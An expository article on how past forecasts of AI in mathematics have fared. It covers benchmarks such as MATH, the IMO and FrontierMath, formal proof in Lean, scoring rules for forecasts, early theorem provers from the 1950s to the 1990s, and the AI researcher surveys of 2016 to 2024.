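# The track record of forecasts about automated mathematical reasoning

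## What was forecast and how a forecast is scored

People have put dates and probabilities on what machines would do in mathematics since the 1950s. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, included a forecast of when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, had given this a 2.3% chance. Domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, did somewhat better at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

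Forecasters of this kind also put dates on transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can check those dates yet. Many of the forecasts about mathematics have come due, and they are easier to score because people seldom disagree for long about whether a mathematical answer is right.

### From school problems to research

The easiest milestone is the competition problem with a short answer. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents MATH, a collection of 12,500 such problems from American school contests. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles a boy can pick from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles (seven). A program compares the model's final answer with the stored one, allowing for differences of notation such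 as 0.5 and 1/2. It does not check the reasoning, so a right answer reached by a bad argument earns full credit. For comparison, six university students each tried 20 of the problems in an hour, without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time IMO gold medallist got 18. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

The IMO is the leading mathematics contest for school students, and its problems require proofs. Each country sends a team of up to six, and contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Human graders mark each solution from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, explained that a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three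 of the ten years before 2025, and five were needed in the other seven. A forecast of "gold" is therefore partly a forecast of how well teenagers will do on that year's paper. The Putnam competition is the equivalent for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, with twelve proof problems worth 10 points each.

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI launched in November 2024, returns to short answers but raises the mathematics to research level. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it, and all but twelve remain private, so it is unlikely that a model's training text contained the answers. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, and scores 1 or 0. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate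 problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and that Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The mathematician Yang-Hui He, who wrote problems for Tier 4, recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that every answer had to be a single exact number of some 20 digits or more, which meant the organisers did not have to check proofs and also makes a lucky guess all but impossible.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which matters when scoring forecasts about the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems, leaving 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Forecasts of FrontierMath scores made before then were therefore about a somewhat different test.

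### Formal proof

A formal proof spells out every step down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check them all. This is roughly the definition in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* by Thomas Hales (2026), who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. An ordinary published proof leaves out the steps its author expects an expert to fill in, and errors can go unnoticed in those gaps.

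Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular language for formal proofs among mathematicians. A user writes the theorem's statement and then its proof as code. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that does nothing except check each step against the rules. If any step fails, the proof does not compile. Users can cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library that holds nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count, so they don't have to start from the axioms every time. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate mathematics.

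This settles correctness because the reader only needs to know that the kernel works and that the code states the theorem people care about, instead of having to follow a 300-page argument.

The second condition takes some care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard's formalisation project at Imperial College London, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for whole numbers with $n$ at least 3. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This slip is harmless, since no proof of the false statement would compile. But a proof of a different, weaker theorem does compile, and a hurried reader may mistake it for a proof of the real one. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October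 2026. Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Kernels have had bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's official kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. A week-old copy of the main independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people turned to con-leche to check it, its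 creator recalls in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Once someone has read the statement and several kernels have accepted the proof, there is little room for dispute.

Forecasts about formal proof have mostly concerned theorems that humans had already proved. Formalising these theorems requires a machine to translate a known argument and fill in every step the original proof skipped, but not to find a new idea. The task is also hard to place on a scale of difficulty, since formalising a textbook lemma is far easier than solving most FrontierMath problems, while Fermat's Last Theorem was the last item left on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model finished formalising that theorem in September 2026.

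### Open problems, and what counts as solving one

Open problems have no answer key, and they vary so widely that "an AI solves an open problem" could mean many things. Thomas Bloom's catalogue of some 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős includes both deep problems and merely neglected ones. Epoch AI has tried to make the claim more precise in two ways. For one collection, described by He, proposers and referees graded about fifty open problems in advance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". For another, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Bloom chose 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, each stated in Lean, for AI systems to prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

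The hardest targets that forecasters commonly name are the Millennium Prize Problems. In May 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, with no time limit: the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture, the Navier–Stokes equation, P versus NP, the Poincaré conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, and Yang–Mills and the mass gap.

They also show why the criteria for resolving a forecast, or deciding whether the event has happened, need to be fixed in advance. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute considers a solution. Levent Alpöge announced the formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Two weeks later, the institute's *Millennium Prize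 Problems Update* (2026) called the moment one of "enormous historic significance" but kept to its unhurried process because the prize rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. A forecast that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 therefore resolves yes, while a forecast that AI would earn a Millennium Prize by then resolves no, because a proof announced in November could not complete the two-year wait in time.

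Smaller ambiguities cause the same problem. At the 2024 IMO, Google's AlphaProof system took several days on problems that contestants must finish in hours, and whether that counts depends on the wording of the question. Some predictions could never be resolved. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's description of Tier 4 of FrontierMath as 50 problems "with some potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades". Even if an AI solved 48 of the 50 next week, that would not prove the description wrong.

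### The forms a forecast takes

The most useful form of forecast gives the probability of an event by a date, such as a 10% chance that an AI wins IMO gold by the end of 2025. Surveys often ask instead for a median year, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median is easy to compare with what happened, but it doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks the event is by other dates. Of two people who both say 2032, one may give the event a 5% chance of happening by 2025 and the other 30%.

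For benchmarks, forecasters usually spread their probability over a range of scores, for example 20% on a result below 30, 50% on a result from 30 to 50, and 30% on anything higher. They are then scored on how much probability they placed where the result fell. Some forecasts are conditional and can be scored only if the condition is met. Before the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results.

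Bets come at odds. If the odds are $a$ to $b$ against an event, the matching probability is

$$p = \frac{b}{a+b},$$

so 9 to 1 against means 1/10, or 10%. Going the other way, the odds against are $(1-p)/p$ to 1, which turns the superforecasters' 2.3% into about 42 to 1. A bet reveals less than a stated probability does. Suppose one person stakes $10 that a machine will win gold by a certain year and another stakes $90 that it won't. The first expects to profit if she thinks the chance is above 10%, the second if he thinks it is below. She might believe 12% or 80%.

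In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of about 10%. The price matches the probability less closely when few people trade, when fees are high, or when a buyer's money would sit idle for years before the contract pays out.

### Scoring

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

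$$B = (p - o)^2.$$

Take an invented forecast of 10% for an event that then happens. The score is $(0.1 - 1)^2 = 0.81$. Had the event not happened, it would have been $(0.1 - 0)^2 = 0.01$. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. (Some writers add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

The log score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, in bits:

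$$L = -\log_2(\text{probability given to what happened}).$$

The logarithmic score for the same 10% forecast is $-\log_2 0.1 = 3.32$ bits if the event happens and $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.15$ bits if it doesn't. Both rules reward honesty, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by saying 10%. The rules differ in how they score extreme forecasts.

| Forecast | Odds against | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
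|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 0.81 | 3.32 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 0.98 | 6.64 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

If an event happens, a forecast of 1% does only slightly worse than a forecast of 10% on the Brier score, which cannot go above 1. The log score for the 1% forecast is twice that for the 10% forecast, and for a forecast of 0% it is infinite. The log score is therefore more useful when the difference between "unlikely" and "practically impossible" matters.

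Neither score shows whether the forecaster expected the event too early (overestimating progress) or too late (underestimating it). A forecast of 90% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81, the same as a forecast of 10% for an event that does.

For dates, the horizon ratio does record direction:

$$H = \frac{\text{actual wait}}{\text{forecast wait}}.$$

If a forecaster in 2020 expects an event in 2032 and it happens in 2024, the forecast wait was 12 years and the actual wait was 4, so $H = 4/12 = 0.33$. A ratio below 1 means that the event came sooner than forecast, and a ratio above 1 means that it came later. An event that has not happened yet has only a minimum ratio, which rises over time. For example, if someone in 2000 expected a result within 10 years and it has not come by 2026, the ratio is at least 2.6. Averaging only over events that have already happened leaves out the overdue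 ones and makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were.

### What one surprise can show

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so things given a 20% probability should happen about one time in five. It is a property of a set of forecasts, and no single outcome can refute it. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events, there is a 65% chance that at least one will happen, but only about a 1 in 600 chance that five or more will. These figures depend on the events being unrelated. One unexpected advance in training methods can raise scores on MATH, the IMO and FrontierMath together, so three misses with that single cause are closer to one piece of evidence of poor calibration than to three.

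When an event that a forecaster called unlikely happens, it is evidence that the forecaster is miscalibrated, and the evidence is stronger the lower the stated probability was. Suppose an observer is 90% confident that a forecaster is calibrated, and gives the other 10% to the possibility that events this forecaster calls unlikely have an even chance of happening. The forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, and it happens. That outcome was five times as probable on the second hypothesis (50% against 10%), so the observer's odds of miscalibration move from 1:9 to 5:9, and the probability rises from 10% to 36%. If the forecaster had said 2%, the factor would have been 25 and the probability would have risen to 74%.

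That arithmetic assumes that the observer picked the forecast before knowing the outcome, but people tend to remember a forecast because it failed. The Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions when it published its results. If superforecasters had put 2.3% on an independent event in each of those 38, and had been perfectly calibrated, the chance of at least one event happening would still have been 59%.

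## Early predictions of machine theorem proving, 1956 to 2000

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. The program looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program was given the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter and proved 38. It found a new and better proof of one of them, theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. The three men then wrote a short article listing the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish it, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*.

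The theorems were elementary. The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to prove Theorem 2.45, that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. The difficulty came from modus ponens, the rule that q follows from p and "if p then q". A program that works backwards from q has to find a suitable p, and p can be any statement of any length. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that an automatic search through all possible proofs would take thousands of years to reach 2.45. They instead used heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the search but may miss the proof.

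In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang got round the problem with better logic. His *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) describes a set of rules that does without modus ponens, so that every line of a proof consists of pieces of the theorem itself. A line of the form $A \Rightarrow B, C$ means that if A is true, then at least one of B and C is true. Theorem 2.45 then takes four lines:

$$
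\begin{aligned}
\neg(P \lor Q) &\Rightarrow \neg P \\
&\Rightarrow \neg P,\; P \lor Q \\
P &\Rightarrow P \lor Q \\
P &\Rightarrow P,\; Q
\end{aligned}
$$

The second and third lines each remove a "not" by moving the formula it negates to the other side of the arrow. The fourth splits the "or" into its two parts. P is now on both sides, so the last line is true whether P and Q are true or false, and the theorem follows. Each step removes one logical symbol, so the procedure always stops, either with a proof or with a counterexample.

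Wang's program proved more than 200 theorems from the first five chapters of *Principia* in 37 minutes, and spent all but 3 of those minutes reading the input and printing. It proved theorem 2.45 in about 3 seconds. The two programs ran on different computers, but the gap is too large for hardware alone to explain. Another of Wang's programs, which handled statements containing "for all" and "there exists", proved 139 of the 158 theorems in the next five chapters.

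### The forecast of 1958

Simon announced the best-known early forecast about machine mathematics on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. The text was published two months later as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new ...". They also predicted that, in the same period, a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would write music that critics found beautiful, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. They did not attach probabilities to any of the four predictions.

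*1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints the passages in which Simon and Newell explained their predictions. Operations research had so far dealt with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, but most of an executive's important decisions are not like that. Simon and Newell believed they now had the elements of a theory of how people solve problems that lack this structure, and that any large computer could be programmed to show intuition, insight and learning. Their main example was the Logic Theorist. They also cited a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed in the style of Palestrina, and another that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer. Simon warned the audience that successful programs of this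 kind were "still very few".

The forecast extrapolated from a few early successes and how quickly they had come. The Logic Theorist was also weak evidence that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Whitehead and Russell had already chosen, stated and proved all 52 theorems on its list, and none would have counted as important if it had been new.

Wang was nearly as hopeful as Simon and Newell and described much the same future, but he named no year, so his expectations can't be scored. He thought his approach could lead "in the not too remote future" to machine proofs of difficult new theorems. He expected machines to become useful sooner for formalising mathematics, and had originally wanted a computer to use standard textbooks as outlines and fill in every gap.

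### How the provers searched

For most of the next four decades, programs searched for proofs by resolution, a method J. A. Robinson published in 1965. Beeson's 2003 survey, *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, explains the method's parts.

The program proves a theorem by contradiction. It adds the theorem's negation to the axioms and rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of simple statements joined by "or". Resolution takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, removes that pair and joins what is left. From "p or r" and "not p or q", it derives "r or q". If the program derives an empty clause, it has reached a contradiction, which proves the theorem.

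Suppose the program has to prove that 12 is even. It starts with the clauses "x is not divisible by 4, or x is even" and "12 is divisible by 4", and adds "12 is not even". If x is 12, "x is not divisible by 4" cancels with "12 is divisible by 4", which leaves "12 is even". That cancels with "12 is not even", and nothing remains. A procedure called unification finds the value of x that makes two statements match, and it also works on much more complicated expressions.

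Robinson proved that if a set of clauses is contradictory, resolution can always derive the empty clause from it. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. Every new clause can combine with all the earlier ones, and most combinations contribute nothing to the proof. In a hypothetical search that starts with 100 clauses, where one pair in ten yields a new clause, the first round adds 495 clauses, the second about 17,000 and the third about 16 million. A human mathematician would ignore nearly all of them. If the statement isn't a theorem, the search may never stop.

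Much of the research after 1965 tried to delay the point at which programs ran out of time or memory. The results remained narrow. Beeson cites a master's thesis that examined about 150 exercises on ring theory, a standard topic in undergraduate algebra. Only 14 could be translated straightforwardly into a typical prover's language, and the program Otter could prove those 14. The others involved concepts such as whole numbers, subsets or maps between rings. Provers of the time also had trouble with definitions because they either always expanded them or never did, whereas a mathematician expands a definition only when that helps. Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving* concludes that none of these systems had widespread success in mathematics.

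### When the forecast came true

Simon's ten-year deadline, counted from the banquet, was November 1967. (Beeson believes that Simon first made the prediction in 1956, which would move the deadline a year earlier.) The prediction arguably came true in time. In 1966, a user guiding an interactive prover called SAM towards a proof of a known theorem noticed that one of the equations it had derived led directly to the answer to a related open question. The computer had derived the key equation for a new theorem, but a person recognized how to use it, and few would call the new theorem important.

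In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which had been open for more than a century. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the problem to 1,476 cases, which a computer checked, and the journal's editors wanted a second, independent program to confirm the result. The theorem is certainly important, but Beeson does not count the proof as fulfilling the forecast, because the mathematicians had the ideas and the computer only calculated. The same objection applies to Clement Lam's proof that a certain finite geometry, the projective plane of order 10, does not exist, which henry (1989) reported to an internet newsgroup in *Computers in mathematical proofs*. Lam's calculation took 3,000 hours on a Cray-1 supercomputer and, unlike the four-colour cases, could not have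 been checked by hand even in principle.

Beeson's own date is 10 December 1996, when the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a program had proved the Robbins conjecture. Herbert Robbins had posed the problem in the 1930s. It concerns a system with an addition and a "complement" $n(x)$, in which the order and grouping of a sum make no difference and

$$n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.$$

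The question is whether these laws imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Earlier work had shown that it was enough to derive one other equation,

$$n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.$$

EQP, a program William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, ran for eight days and found a derivation only fifteen lines long. The problem suited a search program unusually well because it has few symbols and needs no definitions or whole numbers, but the logician Alfred Tarski had studied it without finding a proof.

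In a mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Sullivan (1997) also thought Robbins was the closest match, but objected that the program "did not 'discover' this theorem" because a human had conjectured it. The forecast's wording allows this objection, since "discover and prove" seems to require two things. But Simon and Newell said in the same address that the Logic Theorist could "discover proofs" of theorems that were already in a book, so they also used "discover" to mean finding a proof.

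| What the forecast requires | First clear case | Year | Error against 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program contributes to a new result | SAM | 1966 | 1 year early |
| A computer does an essential part of an important proof | Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 9 years late |
| A program finds the whole proof of an open problem | Robbins conjecture | 1996 | 29 years late |
| A program does so for a problem of the first rank | Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | 59 years late |

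The horizon ratio therefore lies between 0.9 and 6.9, depending on the reading. If the computer must also think up the theorem, none of the four cases qualifies, because people had already posed all four questions. The 1996 date seems the most defensible, because EQP found the proof itself and the result was new. Only the result's importance is in doubt, and it was arguably important because the problem had resisted good mathematicians for sixty years. If 1996 is the right date, Simon and Newell were wrong by a factor of about four. Their chess forecast was off by about as much, since IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997.

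In an email published in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that he would make them again for the same reasons. This defense is fair if the question is whether machines would eventually do these things, which many people doubted in 1957. But the forecast gave a date, and by 1967 it had failed on all but the most generous reading.

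### The sceptics

Doubts appeared in print later in 1958, in a *Letter to the Editor* in the same journal. The letter gave "Never make negative predictions" as a rule for anyone who wished to be honoured as a prophet in his own time.

The most prominent critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 paper compared AI research to alchemy. In a talk, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI forecasting, summarized the paper as claiming that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential. The claim gave no date. It was a better guide to the following ten or twenty years than Simon and Newell's optimism, but it was wrong about what computers could ever do. *AI prediction case study 2*, an essay on the 1965 paper, credits Dreyfus with a good knowledge of the field and calls the outcome a "partial vindication". It adds that this would have been hard to foresee, because Dreyfus was an outsider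 and outsiders' predictions usually fail. It concludes that computer scientists in 1965 should at least have allowed that some of his analysis might be right.

Other sceptics argued from logic. In 1936 Alan Turing had shown that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from given axioms. Kurt Gödel had shown earlier that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, if a program can list them, leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's result made AI impossible, because a machine could not recognise that its own unprovable statement was true, while a human could. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reply that the argument treats a real program as an ideal reasoner that knows every consequence of its axioms, when it may be more like a fallible person. Wang had already pointed out that, in practice,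 nobody had found an ordinary theorem of number theory that the usual axioms could not prove. Neither Turing's result nor Gödel's rules out a machine that proves more theorems than people do. Like Dreyfus, Lucas gave no year in which his claim could be checked.

### What mathematicians expected around 2000

By the 1990s mathematicians were making long-range forecasts of their own. The use of computers in proofs had started an argument about whether mathematics would keep its standard of certainty, and *The Death of Proof* (Horgan, 1993) brought that argument to the readers of *Scientific American*. Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician who lists his computer as a co-author, expected that standard to weaken. His 1993 essay *Theorems for a Price* imagines the abstract of a paper from about 2100. It announces that Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is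 almost certainly true, and that a complete proof would cost $10 billion.

In his 2000 essay *Rough Structure and Classification*, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers argued that computers could overtake people at proving theorems within the century. This was a bold forecast when EQP was the state of the art, but it allowed a hundred years, and a machine had settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics after 26 years. Gowers did not specify how to compare computers with mathematicians at proving theorems in general, so it is not yet clear whether his forecast has come true.

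In 2003 Beeson put computers at "approximately freshman level" in mathematics. He listed what they still had to learn, including definitions, induction and the handling of sets and sequences. He thought this would occupy researchers for at least a generation, after which computers would have roughly the abilities of a student starting a PhD. He called this possible but not inevitable, because the money and effort might not come. He proposed not even thinking about automating subjects such as Galois theory and algebraic topology.

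If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Beeson's date is 2028 at the earliest. Machines went well past the level of a new PhD student before then, so his forecast was too late, though by much less than Simon and Newell's was too early. His other prediction, that no computer would soon produce a 500-page proof answering a famous open question, held up for two decades. Both predictions assumed that progress would come from adding missing abilities one at a time to programs like Otter. The systems that eventually passed the PhD-student level were language models trained on large amounts of text, which could use definitions and induction without anyone programming a method for each.

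### How far to trust the reviews

These forecasts are too few to show a general pattern, but Armstrong and Sotala drew on a larger set of 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s. The researchers assigned a single median date to each of the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI. The most common forecast put it 15 to 25 years away. The data didn't support the popular joke that people predict human-level AI for just before their own deaths. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

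The finding about experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not label people as experts or non-experts. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or a philosophical argument, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated this column as a list of experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was an error.

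Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by type of forecaster. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among researchers on artificial general intelligence, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else, or 36% overall. The predictions still showed a preference for that range, but most fell outside it. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

Recorded predictions about AI are sparsest for this early period. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes an edited version of MIRI's collection, counts only six from before 1980. Those six probably gave shorter waits than later predictions did, which is consistent with early overconfidence, but six public statements cannot show what the field believed. People who make public predictions about AI also tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys.

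The one large survey from the period, Donald Michie's 1970s poll of 63 researchers, suggests the same. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that these researchers were apparently more pessimistic than the six public forecasters, and not substantially more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. The comparison is rough because Michie's questionnaire seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years. It is still evidence against the common argument, which Muehlhauser (2016) examines, that AI researchers' current forecasts should be discounted because the field has always promised too much. Simon and Newell did promise too much in 1957, but they are remembered because they did, and most of their colleagues published no date.

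## Surveys of AI researchers on mathematical milestones, 2016 to 2024

The early public predictions are a poor guide to what the field believed because they came only from people who chose to publish forecasts. A survey reduces this bias by asking everyone in a defined group the same questions. The largest one on this subject is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, ran with various collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It is also the best record of when AI researchers expected machines to do serious mathematics.

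### Who took part

The surveys went to people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. In May and June 2016, 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML were contacted, and 352 (21%) responded, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The October 2023 wave covered six venues and went to 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The journal version of that paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) adds the 2022 wave, which went to a random half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors and got 738 responses (17%). The most recent wave, in December 2024, had over 1,000 respondents, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated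 it* (Todd, 2026).

With response rates this low, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. A commenter on Grace's forum post about the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might never have opened the survey. The organisers had tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely in the invitation. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that they also tested a $50 reward on about a thousand people, then offered it to everyone because it raised the response rate. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample.

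The low response from researchers in industry was a larger gap in the 2023 survey. They were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and some of them had seen models that were not yet public, so their underrepresentation may have made the forecasts later. Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond, but citation counts had no significant effect on forecasts of human-level AI.

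The respondents were domain experts in AI, and the organisers did not select them for any knowledge of mathematics.

### From three numbers to a date

The organisers asked about each milestone in two ways and assigned respondents to one or the other at random. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents gave the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so they should agree.

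The two versions of the question produce different answers, most clearly for high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers from 2023. When respondents had to name a number of years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. When they were given a number of years and had to name a probability (the fixed-years version), the median answer was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years, the longest period used for this question (instead of 50). The fixed-years version produced later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

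Changing the wording from *tasks* to *occupations* had an even larger effect. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for all occupations the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, if not identical. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the survey, called the 2023 results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

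To combine the answers, the organisers first fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points. They use a gamma distribution, for which the probability that the event has happened within $t$ years is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}} \int_0^t x^{k-1} e^{-x/\theta}\,dx.$$

Here $k$ controls the shape of the curve and $\theta$ stretches it over time. A computer chooses the values that bring the curve as close as possible to the three answers, measured by the sum of the squared gaps in probability. The organisers then average the curves of all $N$ respondents,

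$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t),$$

and report the year in which $\bar F$ reaches 50%.

This year is usually called the median, but it is not the middle respondent's answer. If three researchers give a milestone a 90%, a 10% and a 5% chance of being feasible by 2033, the average is 35%, although the middle researcher said 10%. The difference is largest when a few people expect an event soon and most expect it much later.

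A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski found one respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such distortions mostly disappeared in the combined forecast, and replacing the gamma with a curve that matches every answer made little difference. Using the median probability instead of the mean made a bigger difference, giving lower probabilities for early dates and higher ones for late dates. The organisers' method, which uses the mean, therefore makes the forecasts look more accurate when an event comes early, as the mathematical ones did.

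### What researchers expected of mathematics

Three of the tasks were mathematical. The first was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam, the undergraduate competition. The second was to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and to think up the theorems too. The third, which the organisers added in 2023, was to solve one problem from a given list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, without further human input.

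| Survey | Match the best Putnam entrants | Prove theorems for top journals | Solve a long-standing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 33.8 years (about 2050) | 43.4 years (about 2060) | Not asked |
| 2022 | No significant difference from 2023 | No significant difference from 2023 | Not asked |
| 2023 | 10 years or less (by 2033) | 22 years (2045) | 27 years (2050) |
| 2024 | – | – | About 29 years (2054) |

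For 2024, Todd gives a date only for the long-standing problem. In the 2016 survey, each respondent saw a random selection of tasks, so only 45 people answered the Putnam question and 31 answered the one about theorems. In 2023, each task had about 250 answers.

Between 2016 and 2023, the expected date for publishable theorems moved about 15 years closer, and the date for the Putnam moved at least 17 years closer. This was unusual, because the expected dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across the surveys had moved further away since 2016. Researchers had therefore noticed that mathematics was becoming easier for machines.

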